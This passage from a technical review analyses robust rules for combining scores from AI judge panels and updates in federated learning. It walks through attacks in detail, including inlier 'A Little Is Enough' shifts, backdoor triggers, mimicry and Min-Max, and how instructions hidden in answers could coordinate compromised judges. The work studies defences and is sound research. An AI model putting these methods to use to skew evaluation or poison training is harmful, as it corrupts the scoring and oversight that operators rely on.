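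Past a certain size, a bigger panel can make things worse by making a wrong result look more certain. Fraiman and colleagues simulated this with a rule that limits the pull of distant scores without discarding them. They placed 20% of the scores at 4σ and calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true centre 95% of the time. The intervals contained it 82% of the time with 20 scores, 45% with 50, 8% with 100, and never with 200. At 200 scores, the intervals were a third as wide as at 20, but centred on the wrong value. The false scores in this simulation were outliers, but any bias that stays constant as the interval narrows has the same effect.

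Fraiman and colleagues also looked for rules that keep both bias and chance error small. With 20% false scores, their best rule for 20 scores keeps the error within 0.90σ in 95% of cases, whatever the false scores are. For 500 scores, this limit falls by about half, to 0.44σ, but no number of scores can bring it below 0.32σ. The best rule lies between the mean and the median and moves towards the median as the number of scores grows. This is a reason to trim less than the median does in small panels, where chance error is the larger problem.

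### When the mean has the smaller worst case

The median's maximum bias grows with σ, but the mean's does not if the scale has fixed ends. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 10, the honest centre is 6 and ε = 20%. Compromised judges who all report 10 raise the mean by 0.8 points (20% of 4), and if they all report 1, they lower it by 1.0 (20% of 5). The same judges can move the median by 0.32σ in either direction.

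| Honest spread σ | Median, up or down | Mean, up | Mean, down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3.0 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The mean has a smaller worst case than the median once σ exceeds about 2.5 points if the attacker wants to raise the score, or about 3.1 if the attacker wants to lower it. Those are large disagreements among honest judges, since at σ = 2.5 about a third of their scores would be more than 2.5 points from 6. When honest judges agree more closely, the median is clearly safer against extreme scores. At σ = 0.5, its worst case is about a fifth of the mean's or less.

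The comparison assumes that honest scores are normally distributed, which is a poor approximation where the two rules cross. With a centre of 6 and σ = 2.5, a normal distribution would put about 5% of honest scores above 10 and 2% below 1, but scores can only run from 1 to 10.

Whatever the distribution of honest scores, an attacker with ε = 20% can raise the median at most to the 62.5th percentile of the honest scores. That shift can be large if honest judges fall into two camps. Suppose 55% of them give an answer 5 and 45% give it 8, so the honest median is 5. If false scores of 8 make up 20% of the total, only 44% of all scores are 5, and the median jumps to 8. The normal formula would have predicted a shift of about half a point. In this case, an attacker could raise the mean by at most 0.73 points.

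Many judges give only whole numbers, which has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If 20% of honest judges give 5, 45% give 6 and 35% give 7, an attacker with 20% of the panel cannot raise the median above 6. If the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%, the same attacker can raise the median to 7. With whole-number scores, the median often does not move and sometimes moves by a full point, and σ alone is a poor predictor of which will happen. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) computes upper and lower limits on maximum bias for categorical data.

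### What RoPoLL proves

In *ROPOLL*, Acharya and colleagues apply Huber's model to panels of AI judges. They assume that honest judges are right on average and that their errors are independent and no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each judge scores d qualities, and the panel combines the scores with the geometric median. Their first theorem gives an upper limit on the geometric median's error, and their second gives a lower limit that applies to every rule for combining scores.

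The upper limit comes from two steps. The first is geometric. If more than half of the judges' score vectors lie within a distance r of the right scores, and q is the share that don't, the geometric median lies within r · (1 − q)/√(1 − 2q) of the right scores. The factor multiplying r is 1.03 at q = 20% and 1.34 at q = 40%, and it grows without bound as q approaches 50%.

The second step finds a distance that works. Let β be a margin for bad luck, to cover honest judges who happen to be far off. All but a share ε + β of the judges then probably lie within a "cluster radius" of the right scores:

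ρ = σ · (3.59√d + √(8 · ln(2(1 − ε)/β)))

The error is therefore at most ρ · (1 − ε − β)/√(1 − 2ε − 2β), with probability at least 1 − exp(−nβ²/2).

Adding judges makes the limit more likely to hold but doesn't lower it, because the number of judges appears only in the probability. An earlier version of the theorem claimed that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Acharya and colleagues now call that version incorrect and say it disagreed with their experiments, in which the error levelled off. Their conference abstract still says that the method converges at the 1/√n rate with up to half the panel adversarial.

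The theorem's upper limit is far too loose to reassure an operator. When each judge gives a single score, the geometric median is the ordinary median, whose maximum bias at ε = 20% is 0.32σ for normal scores. With the paper's suggested default β, the theorem's limit is 9.4σ. If σ is 1 point on a scale from 1 to 10, that limit exceeds the scale's 9-point range. Part of the gap is justified because the theorem also covers chance error and non-normal honest distributions, but most of it comes from loose constants in the proof.

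The theorem's probability guarantee is also weak. For a panel of five with the same ε and β, it guarantees only that the limit holds with at least 5% probability, and a 95% guarantee would take 267 judges. A second version of the theorem, for judges whose errors are correlated, gives the probability as 1 − 1/(β²N), where N is the number of independent judges that the panel is worth. At any correlation above 0.25, this formula is below zero for every panel size, so it guarantees nothing. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges in whether each was close to the right scores. They accept that the formula fails for their three-judge panels but suggest that it would be useful for larger panels with a correlation of 0.2. With the β they use there, it is below zero in that case too.

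Replacing the formula for ρ with distances that Acharya and colleagues measured is a more favourable way to use the result. On HelpSteer 2, a dataset of model answers that people rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities, half of the judges' score vectors were within 2.0 points of the human ratings, 70% within 2.45 and 90% within 4.0, measured as straight-line distance across all five qualities. For a panel of three with one compromised judge, the geometric step gives the following limits if both honest judges are within the stated distance.

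| Distance of honest judges | Share of judges' scores within it | Largest possible error | Error per quality, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 50% | 2.31 | 1.03 |
| 2.45 | 70% | 2.83 | 1.26 |
| 4.00 | 90% | 4.62 | 2.07 |

On a scale from 0 to 4, an error of 2 points on every quality can move an average answer to the top or bottom of the scale. So even with measured distances, the theorem allows errors that would make the scores useless. The limit includes the honest judges' own mistakes, so the theorem does not show that an attacker can cause errors this large.

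Acharya and colleagues also describe an arrangement of scores that reaches the limit exactly, and it is an inlier attack. Suppose two honest judges are each 2 points from the right scores and 2 points from each other. The compromised judge reports scores 2.31 points from the right ones, in line with the midpoint between the honest judges and slightly past it. The geometric median then equals the compromised judge's scores. That judge is only 1.15 points from each honest judge, so anyone looking for the odd one out would suspect an honest judge first. The midpoint of the two honest judges would have been 1.73 points off without the attack, so the attack adds 0.58 points of error.

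### The lower limit

The second theorem shows that any rule's worst-case average error is at least a constant times σ · (√(d/n) + ε/(1 − ε)). The first term is chance error, which shrinks with more judges. The second is 0.11 at ε = 10%, 0.25 at 20%, 0.43 at 30% and 0.67 at 40%, however many judges there are. This rules out the convergence that the conference abstract describes.

The proof of the second term resembles Loh's. If two possible sets of right scores are close enough, the attacker can choose false scores that make the panel's overall distribution identical in both cases, so no rule can distinguish them. Acharya and colleagues find that this works up to a distance of 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε/(2(1 − ε))), which equals exactly twice the median's maximum bias. Any rule must therefore be wrong by at least half that distance in one of the two cases, which is 0.32σ at ε = 20%. The proof uses a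 more general inequality that gives only half of that, 0.16σ.

For a single score, the median reaches the best possible figure in a large panel. It is less clear which rule is best when judges score several qualities. Acharya and colleagues regard the Tukey median as the best rule in theory but too slow to compute. Any line or plane through a point splits the judges into two sides, and the Tukey median is the point where the smallest share left on one side by any such split is as large as possible. They say that the geometric median's worst case is up to about 2.2 times as large with five qualities.

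The exact figures for large panels are more favorable to the geometric median. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) quotes Chen and Tyler's formula for the Tukey median's maximum bias with two or more qualities, σ · Φ⁻¹((1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε))). This maximum is 0.67σ at ε = 20% and becomes infinite at ε = 1/3, although Acharya and colleagues give the Tukey median's breakdown point as one half.

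In a geometric median, each judge pulls the result towards its own scores with the same force, however far away they are. The compromised judges do the most damage by all pulling in one direction, and the result settles where the honest judges' combined pull cancels theirs. With five qualities, independent normal errors of size σ on each, and ε = 20%, the maximum bias is 0.60σ from the honest centre. Taking a separate median for each quality gives 0.71σ. Under these assumptions, the Tukey median has a smaller maximum bias than the geometric median only with seven or more qualities.

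A compromised judge's pull on the result does not depend on how far its scores are from the honest centre, so the compromised judges can place their scores exactly at the intended result, 0.60σ from that centre. When judges score five qualities, an honest judge's small errors on each add up, so more than 99% of honest judges would be farther from the centre than the compromised ones.

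## "A Little Is Enough" and later attacks on distributed training

Several years before panels of AI judges came into use, researchers developed attacks on distributed training that stay inside the range of honest values. In distributed training, many computers, called workers, train one model together. In each round, a central server sends every worker the current model. Each worker computes from its own share of the data how the model's parameters should change, and the server combines these updates into the next version of the model. In federated learning, the workers are phones, hospitals or other parties that keep their data private, so the server cannot check what data produced an update.

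If the server takes a plain average, a single faulty or malicious worker can set the result to any value. Researchers therefore proposed rules that discard distant updates. A trimmed mean treats each parameter separately, just as a panel treats each score. Krum keeps only the update with the smallest total squared distance to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2m updates, then takes their trimmed mean.

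*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) pointed out that these rules assume an attacker must make large changes to do harm. Its attack makes a small change to every parameter, in the same direction each round.

### How the attack works

An attacker who controls m of the n workers repeats four steps in each round:

1. For each parameter, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the corrupted workers would have sent if they were honest.
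2. Count how many honest workers the attacker still needs for a majority: s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. Find the z for which about s workers should have values above μ + zσ.
4. Have every corrupted worker send μ + zσ for every parameter.

If s honest workers send higher values, more than half of all values are at or above μ + zσ, and μ + zσ becomes the median.

The first step uses only the corrupted workers' own data. That is enough if all workers draw their data from the same source, but a small group gives a rough estimate. With twelve corrupted workers, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.3σ.

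In the paper's example, the attacker controls 24 of 50 workers and needs 2 more. The first version of the paper sets z = 1.75 because 2 of 50 is 4%, and 4% of a normal distribution lies above 1.75σ. But only the 26 honest workers can be above the target, and 4% of 26 is about one worker, not two. At z = 1.75, at least two honest workers are above the target on only about 28% of parameters, although the paper says this will happen with high probability.

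The version submitted to the NeurIPS conference appears to correct this. One of the published NeurIPS reviews (2019) restates the condition as Φ(z) ≤ (n − m − s)/(n − m), which counts honest workers only. With 24 of 50 workers corrupted, the fraction is 24/26 and z is 1.43. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), uses the same count. Even at 1.43, at least two honest workers are higher on only about 60% of parameters, because the formula sets the average number of higher honest workers to two, and the actual number varies between parameters. To be the median 95% of the time, the attacker would have to reduce the shift to about 0.95σ.

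Aiming too high does not weaken an attack on a plain median, because the median still moves to its upper limit. It can weaken an attack on Krum, which uses distances between values, or on the trimmed mean that Baruch and colleagues tested, which keeps the n − 2m values nearest the median instead of cutting a fixed number from each end.

### What the experiments found

Baruch and colleagues trained two small image classifiers with 51 workers. One had about 80,000 parameters and read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other had about a million and sorted small colour photographs from CIFAR10 into ten classes. The researchers first measured how much harm a given shift does if every worker applies it and the server takes a plain average.

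| Shift in every parameter | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

CIFAR10 is the harder task, so honest workers' updates to the model vary more. This makes σ larger relative to the average update, so the attacker can submit values further from the mean without standing out.

In the CIFAR10 experiment, the attacker controlled 20% of the workers and used z = 1. The reported falls in accuracy must be relative, since a classifier with 59.6% accuracy cannot lose 66 percentage points. The last column shows the accuracies calculated from these relative falls.

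| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The two tables together show that the plain average did best because averaging dilutes a 1σ shift from a fifth of the workers to 0.2σ. Krum selected a corrupted update and used it undiluted, so its result is almost the same as when every worker shifted by 1σ.

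The trimmed mean falls in between. If values are normally distributed, the corrupted values at 1σ are close enough to the median that this version of the rule keeps all ten and discards about twenty honest values instead. The result moves by about 0.5σ, compared with about 0.3σ for the ordinary trimmed mean, which cuts a fifth from each end. Bulyan has a worse form of the same weakness, because its first stage can discard honest workers and keep corrupted ones. If 12 of 51 workers are corrupted, they can supply 12 of the 27 updates that reach the second stage.

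Krum relies on distance, and its failure follows from how distances add up over the d parameters. If honest values vary independently with the same σ, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². An update that is 1σ too high on every parameter is also about 2dσ² from each honest one, so it is no farther from them than they are from one another. The corrupted workers also send identical updates, so the distance between them is zero. When Krum adds up the 39 smallest squared distances for each of the 51 workers, an honest worker gets about 78dσ² and a corrupted one about 60dσ².

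On MNIST, with 12 corrupted workers and z = 1.5, the plain average again did best, followed by the trimmed mean, Bulyan and Krum. Baruch and colleagues explain that averaging reduced the shift to 0.24 × 1.5σ = 0.36σ, which had only a minor effect on accuracy. This doesn't quite explain why the trimmed mean did worse, since under a normal distribution it should have moved by about 0.3σ, slightly less than the average did. Perhaps the workers' real parameters were not normally distributed.

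The tests also used larger shifts than the paper's formula allows. For 12 corrupted workers out of 51, the first version gives z = 0.60, and counting only honest workers gives 0.36. At a shift of 1.5σ, about 3 of the 39 honest workers would be higher, but the attacker needs 14 for a majority. The experiments show that small, consistent shifts do harm, but they don't test the formula for choosing z. The false values were still inliers in the sense used for judges, since at least one honest worker would be above 1.5σ on about 93% of parameters.

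Going back to averaging would not protect the server. Baruch and colleagues propose a mixed attack in which one corrupted worker sends extreme values and the others send μ + zσ. If the server averages, the extreme worker ruins the model. If it uses a robust rule, the rule removes the extreme worker, but the others still shift the result. They did not test this combination, but the arithmetic of a median favours the attacker, because an extreme value on the attacker's side of the median counts as much as a moderate one.

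### Backdoors

The same margin can hide a backdoor. The attacker trains a copy of the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appears, penalizing it for straying from the honest mean, and then cuts back any parameter that has moved more than zσ. Baruch and colleagues needed only z = 0.2 with 12 of 51 workers. Their trigger was a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of an image, meant to make the model answer with the first class.

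| Rule | MNIST: trigger worked | CIFAR10: trigger worked | CIFAR10: accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 36.9% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

An operator who did not know what accuracy to expect on a new task could easily miss a fall from 59.6% to 55.6%. The plain average looks safe here, but when "A Little Is Enough" raised z to 1 on MNIST and gave the backdoor more weight in training, the trigger worked 100% of the time against averaging too.

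The NeurIPS reviewers liked the idea more than the evidence. One called the experiments oversimplified, with small datasets and a single fixed set-up. Another complained that the paper did not state whether the corrupted workers in the tests had only their own data. A third asked whether showing that defences fail outside their assumptions was a tautology, and wanted more analysis of the assumption that honest workers vary little. The conference abstract (2019) reports a third dataset, CIFAR100, and a 50% loss of accuracy with less than 25% of workers colluding.

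### Attacks that bound their distance, reverse the direction or copy

Later attacks mostly changed how the attacker chooses the size and direction of the shift. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), the attacker solves an optimisation problem to find the updates that push the combined model as far as possible in the opposite direction to the one it would otherwise take.

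Min-Max and Min-Sum do not require the attacker to know which rule the server uses. Both start from the average honest update and add a harmful direction multiplied by a factor γ, then look for the largest γ that satisfies a limit on distance. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) gives the limits:

- Min-Max: the false update's distance to the farthest honest update is no more than the largest distance between any two honest updates.
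- Min-Sum: the sum of the false update's squared distances to all honest updates is no more than the largest such sum for an honest update.

With one score per judge, Min-Max always places the false score at the end of the honest range, which makes it the most extreme inlier attack possible. In the seven-judge example used earlier, the honest scores run from 5.0 to 7.0. A false score may be at most 2.0 from the farthest honest score, so it can go no higher than 7.0. Min-Sum also gives 7.0 here. With a million parameters, Min-Max allows a shift of roughly 1σ on each, because at that shift a false update is as far from the honest updates as they are from one another.

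Inner-product manipulation, an attack by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, who also wrote *Phocas*, exploits the fact that robust rules only limit how far the combined update can be from the true one. For the model to improve, the combined update must also point in roughly the right direction. The attacker sends the honest average multiplied by a small negative number, such as −0.1. If honest updates are noisy, this value lies well within their spread. If it also drags the combined update past zero, the model gets worse in that round even though the error in the update was small.

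*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced a mimicry attack in which every corrupted worker copies the same honest worker. The attacker watches the honest workers for about one pass through the data, finds the direction in which they differ most, and picks a worker far out in that direction to copy. No filter can tell the copies from the original by their content, because the content is genuine. The attack does harm by giving one worker's view too much weight, since a view that five workers copy is counted six times.

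They tested this on MNIST with 5 of the 25 workers corrupted. In one condition all workers had similar data, and in the other each honest worker had mostly images of one or two digits.

| Rule | Accuracy with similar data | Accuracy with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Median of each parameter | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

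With similar data, copying achieves little. With different data, the plain average again beats the rules designed to protect it.

### How these attacks fare in newer studies

These attacks are still standard tests. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses the 2019 attack with z = 1.5, along with mimicry, Min-Max and Min-Sum, as representative threats. The 2025 benchmark concludes that the median and Krum work against older attacks that send random noise or reversed updates, and describes the 2019 attack and inner-product manipulation as hard to detect. The benchmark also gives the attacker more information than the original paper did by calculating μ and σ from the honest workers' updates.

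*FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum were ineffective in realistic federated learning, even when the server had no defence. Earlier tests had mostly used updates from one or a few training steps, but in practice a device often trains for many steps before reporting. In these conditions, the largest shift that the distance limits allow is too small to cancel the honest workers' progress. *FedReview* instead uses a cruder attack that reverses an update and scales it up.

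This is consistent with the earlier results because the outcome depends on the ratio of the spread of honest updates to the size of their average. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) notes that robust rules rely on this ratio being small. An attacker who stays within the spread can slow training but not reverse it when honest workers broadly agree on the direction, but if noise dominates, a value within the spread can point in the opposite direction.

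Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that most of these attacks are impractical because they require corrupted workers to exchange information in every round. Attacks typically need about 20% of participants, so in a system with a million phones, an attacker would have to keep 200,000 infected devices in contact without anyone noticing. They think break-ins at several well-guarded hospitals or companies would be no easier to coordinate.

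Their own attack works without contact. Malware gives each infected device the same harmful direction in advance. The device computes an honest update from its own data, then shifts it in that direction, using past versions of the shared model to estimate how large a shift will pass as normal. In tests on six datasets, this attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks. The practical objection therefore applies to constant coordination, and much less to small shifts themselves.

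An attacker may not need to alter the updates. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that supplying only bad training data can do as much harm as sending false updates, as long as the false updates converge over time. Their proof covers systems that learn a personal model for each user and have a convex loss, meaning one without separate valleys, which excludes most neural networks. The result still makes the threat more plausible, because posting misleading data is much easier than taking over a device.

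### Defences that remember each worker

Trimmed means, medians, Krum and Bulyan ignore earlier rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that this limits their accuracy. For any rule whose result stays the same when the workers' names are shuffled in each round, there are simple training problems on which the error never falls below a constant times εσ²/λ, no matter how many rounds are run. Here λ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

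Suppose that in every round a fifth of the values for some parameter are unusually high. The same fifth of the workers may always send the high values, in which case the server should ignore them. Or every worker may send a high value in one round out of five because some of the data really does produce high values, in which case the server should count them. The server can't distinguish these cases without the workers' names, so any rule that doesn't use names must be wrong in at least one of them. Loh's proof about the median's maximum bias works the same way.

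In their remedy, worker momentum, each worker sends a running average of its updates instead of the latest one. With the common setting of 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten rounds. Honest workers' random errors partly cancel, which cuts their variance about tenfold and their standard deviation to about a third. Averaging doesn't shrink the push from a corrupted worker that always pushes the same way, so a push of 1σ that used to look ordinary is now three or more standard deviations from the centre. The attacker can still hide by pushing less, but then does less harm.

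They combine this with a rule called centered clipping. The server takes the difference between each worker's update and the previous round's result, shortens any difference that exceeds a set limit, and moves the previous result by the average difference. This limits the influence of distant workers while counting nearby ones as a plain average would. The guarantee is loose, since it covers at most 10% corrupted workers and contains a constant of 4,000, but the method did well in practice. In tests on CIFAR10 with 25 workers, 5 of them corrupted, momentum helped most rules against the 2019 attack. Centered clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without an attacker, but without momentum it too lost a lot of accuracy to the 2019 attack.

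Memory helps only if the corrupted workers stay the same. If the attacker can corrupt a different set in each round, the lower limit on the error applies to every method, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that servers register participants in advance.

The other limit of momentum is that averaging over time removes only random errors. If honest workers hold different data, their updates differ in every round, and momentum doesn't remove those differences. "Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing" proves that some error is then unavoidable in general, because a server cannot distinguish a malicious worker from an honest one with unusual data. The exception is a model large enough to fit every worker's data at once. Honest workers' updates then become more similar as training continues, which makes an attacker easier to detect.

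Bucketing reduces the differences between updates by putting them into random groups, averaging each group and applying the robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, accuracy under the mimicry attack rose from 64.3% to 78.6% for the median and from 78.9% to 91.2% for the geometric median. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) emphasises a drawback of grouping. If every corrupted worker lands in a different group of two, the share of corrupted averages is twice the share of corrupted workers. The paper's alternative, averaging each update with its nearest neighbours, had consistently lower error in its tests.

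### From workers to judges

The arithmetic for a single parameter is the same as for a single score, so false values close to the centre again move a plain average less than a trimmed mean or a median. The experiments with distributed training confirm that this reversal of the usual ranking occurs in real systems, at least when the attacker does not also send an extreme value. They also suggest that the attack does the most damage where honest participants disagree most, as on CIFAR10.

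The method for choosing z does not work for judge panels because they are too small. For one compromised judge on an odd-sized panel, the honest-only formula always gives z = 0, which means reporting the honest mean. The formula is meant to give a value that is likely to become the median, but a single judge does more harm by reporting a high score so that an honest score becomes the median. One compromised judge also cannot estimate σ from its own score, so the attacker would have to run copies of the honest judges.

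In other ways, small panels make the attacker's job easier. An attacker doesn't need a botnet to control two judges out of seven. The judges also don't need to communicate if one instruction hidden in an answer gives the same goal to every judge that follows it, as the malware in *XFED* does for phones.

In training, each worker sends a million numbers, and many tiny errors add up to a broken model even if none of them matters alone. A judge sends only one score or a handful, so a shift of 0.3σ in one score doesn't build up in the same way, but it matters if it crosses a threshold or changes a ranking. Single scores also leave less evidence of an attack, because two honest judges can easily both give an answer 7 out of 10. In the 2019 attack, by contrast, all corrupted workers send the same million numbers, which honest workers would almost never do, so a server could catch them by looking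 for duplicates unless the attacker added some noise.

Mimicry works particularly well as an attack on AI judge panels. In the seven-judge example, the two reports of 6.4 that moved the median as far as possible were exact copies of an honest judge's score. An attacker can copy a score without calculating any statistics, and the copy is as reasonable as the original. If one honest judge is usually more generous than the rest, copying that judge raises scores on most outputs.

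The largest difference between attacking distributed training and attacking a panel of judges is repetition. In distributed training, each round starts from the model that the attack damaged in the last round, so small shifts accumulate. When a panel scores an answer once for evaluation, nothing carries over to the next answer. Shifts do accumulate when the scores serve as rewards, because the model trained on one batch of distorted scores writes the answers in the next. Even then, the attacker must favour some answers over others. Pushing every parameter up by zσ ruins a classifier, but raising every answer's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking and has no effect on training methods that only compare answers with each other.

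The combined value also serves a different purpose in each field. In distributed training, the target is the average of the honest updates, so a median can be wrong even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Median-based rules did not exceed 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits, because they ignored workers with the rarer ones. The operator of a judge panel may want the middle opinion itself, in which case its difference from the mean is not an error.

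History could help judge panels too, since an operator normally knows which judge gave which score, but both limits on memory apply. Instructions hidden in answers may fool different judges on different answers, so the set of compromised judges does not stay fixed. Judges also resemble workers with different data, because some are consistently stricter or more generous than others. If a judge has always scored half a point higher than the other judges, an operator can see the difference clearly in a long record but can't tell from it whether an attacker caused the difference.

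## What tests on AI judge panels have covered

A few studies have fed false scores into panels of AI models and compared rules for combining the scores. Most of the false scores were extreme. The few that may have been inliers either had no consistent direction or came from tests where the researchers did not state their size.

### Zeros, mirror images and extremes

Acharya and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They collected scores from 13 open-weight models with 4 to 675 billion parameters on three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback each supplied 1,000 answers, rated by humans on five qualities in HelpSteer 2 and by GPT-4 on four in UltraFeedback. HelpSteer 3 supplied pairs of answers with human preferences between them, and the researchers converted each preference to a number from −4 to 4. They formed four panels of three judges, with about 21 to 89 billion parameters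 per panel.

They then replaced individual scores at random, at rates of up to 50%, in four ways:

- **All zeros:** the usual result of a parser failure.
- **Inverted:** the mirror image of the right scores, so that 3 out of 4 becomes 1.
- **Random extremes:** either the lowest or the highest possible score on each quality, with equal probability.
- **Heavy-tailed:** the right score plus 10, plus a random number from a distribution that often produces huge values.

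None of these attacks depends on what the honest judges reported. Some false scores fall within the honest judges' range by chance. Inverting a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 leaves it unchanged, so the resulting score isn't false.

The error below is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared distance from the reference ratings. Both rows are for HelpSteer 2.

| Replacement scores | Rate | Error of the mean | Error of the geometric median |
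|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 40% | about 4,951 | about 9.2 |
| Random extremes | 30% | about 1.45 | 1.18 |

With zeros and inverted scores, the two rules differed by at most about 0.3. With no corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's.

The heavy-tailed result is the most dramatic but the least useful to an operator, because a parser that rejected scores outside HelpSteer 2's range of 0 to 4 would have stopped most of the damage. The geometric median also failed in this test. Its error was 9.2, more than twice the length of the scale, whereas giving every answer a 2 would have kept the error to 2 or less.

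It failed because the corruption affected scores at random, so false scores sometimes formed a majority. At a corruption rate of 40%, at least two of the three scores are false on 35% of answers. That share is 22% at a rate of 30% and 50% at a rate of 50%.

This may also be why the rules differed so little on zeros and inverted scores. Suppose that honest judges are exactly right and every false score for an answer is off by the same amount, D. One false score among three moves the mean by D/3 and the median not at all. Two false scores move the mean by 2D/3 and the median by the full D. At a corruption rate of r, the average squared errors are:

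Mean: D²(r + 2r²)/3

Median: D²(3r² − 2r³)

The mean has the smaller error once r exceeds one sixth. Replacing a 3 with a 0 always lowers the mean, although Acharya and colleagues suggest that these replacements leave it roughly unchanged.

The geometric median did better against random extreme scores because two judges giving such scores rarely match on all five qualities, so they seldom outvote the honest judge. But an attacker who controlled both judges would make their scores match.

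The benchmark results compare the mean, the geometric median and a separate median for each quality, but not the trimmed mean. With three judges the omission matters little, because the trimmed mean with k = 1 is the median. The trimmed mean appears only in a simulation with artificial scores, where it trims half as many scores as it should. The false scores in that simulation are 10 points too high on every quality, which is 33 times the spread of the honest scores.

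### False scores close to the truth

In another test, Acharya and colleagues replaced scores with the reference ratings plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. All three rules became more accurate as more scores were replaced, presumably because the noisy copies were closer to the reference ratings than the judges' own scores. The mean did slightly better than the other two. They conclude that the geometric median has an advantage when scores are biased, but not when they are merely imprecise.

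That conclusion is sound for the scores tested, but none of the tests covered an attack whose scores are close to the truth and always err in the same direction. The scores in the four main tests were usually far from the truth, and the noisy scores were close to it but erred equally in both directions.

### Raising and lowering scores by a fixed amount

Adding a small fixed amount to an honest score would be an inlier attack. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, tested fixed additions of an unknown size. Proof of Quality is a method for paying strangers to run language models on their computers. Other computers, called evaluators, score each output from 0 to 10, and the combined score helps set the payment.

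The study used five evaluators and 2,000 outputs from question answering and summarisation. The evaluators were small models that measure how similar an output is to a reference answer, a much narrower task than most AI judges perform. Each setting had 5,000 simulated rounds, and in each round three of the five evaluators scored one output.

Malicious evaluators added random noise to their honest scores, raised them by b points, lowered them by b points, or occasionally made a larger change in a random direction. Honest evaluators' scores differed from the combined score by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so with b = 1 many raised scores would have been inliers. However, the description of the attacks and the set-up doesn't include the value of b or the payment formula's weights, which readers would need to work b out from the payments.

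Tian and colleagues give figures only for a malicious share of 80% and show the results for lower shares in graphs. The table shows the change in average payment compared with no attack.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Trust-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional larger changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowered scores | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
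| Raised scores | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

With three scores per sample, the trimmed mean is again the median, so their columns are identical.

At 80%, four of the five evaluators are malicious, so every sample of three contains at least two of them. This exceeds the median's breakdown point, so no guarantee applies. The median does worse than the mean against raised and lowered scores, because the mean still gives an honest evaluator a third of the weight whenever the sample includes one. The scores may still have been inaccurate where the changes are small, in the first two rows, because upward and downward errors cancel in an average payment.

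Sampling also weakens the median when a smaller share of evaluators is malicious. A median of all five scores withstands two malicious evaluators. If the network samples only three of the five, the sample includes both malicious evaluators 30% of the time, and they outnumber the one honest evaluator.

The study's best evidence for the median comes from a comparison without an attacker, in which one of the five evaluators was honest but tended to give worse outputs higher scores. The median of all five evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.75 with a measure of correctness, compared with 0.73 for the trimmed mean and 0.58 for the mean.

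### Trust weights that reward staying close

The trust-weighted mean in the last column is meant to learn which evaluators are unreliable. Each evaluator starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the network multiplies the weight by

1 + λ(0.5 − d)

where d is the evaluator's distance from the combined score, divided by 10, and λ sets the speed of learning. The weight cannot leave a fixed range. With λ = 0.1, for illustration, the changes are:

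| Distance from the combined score | Change in trust per round |
|---|---|
| 0 points | +5% |
| 1 point | +4% |
| 2.1 points | +2.9% |
| 5 points | none |
| 8 points | −3% |

An evaluator that is always one point too high therefore gains trust almost as fast as one that always matches the combined score. It loses trust only when it is more than five points away, which is half the scale. Even the least typical honest evaluator was only 2.1 points away on average, so the weights of all five would tend to rise to the maximum. Once the weights are equal, the weighted mean is the same as the mean, which probably explains why those two columns are nearly identical. Tian and colleagues recognise that weights can saturate in this way.

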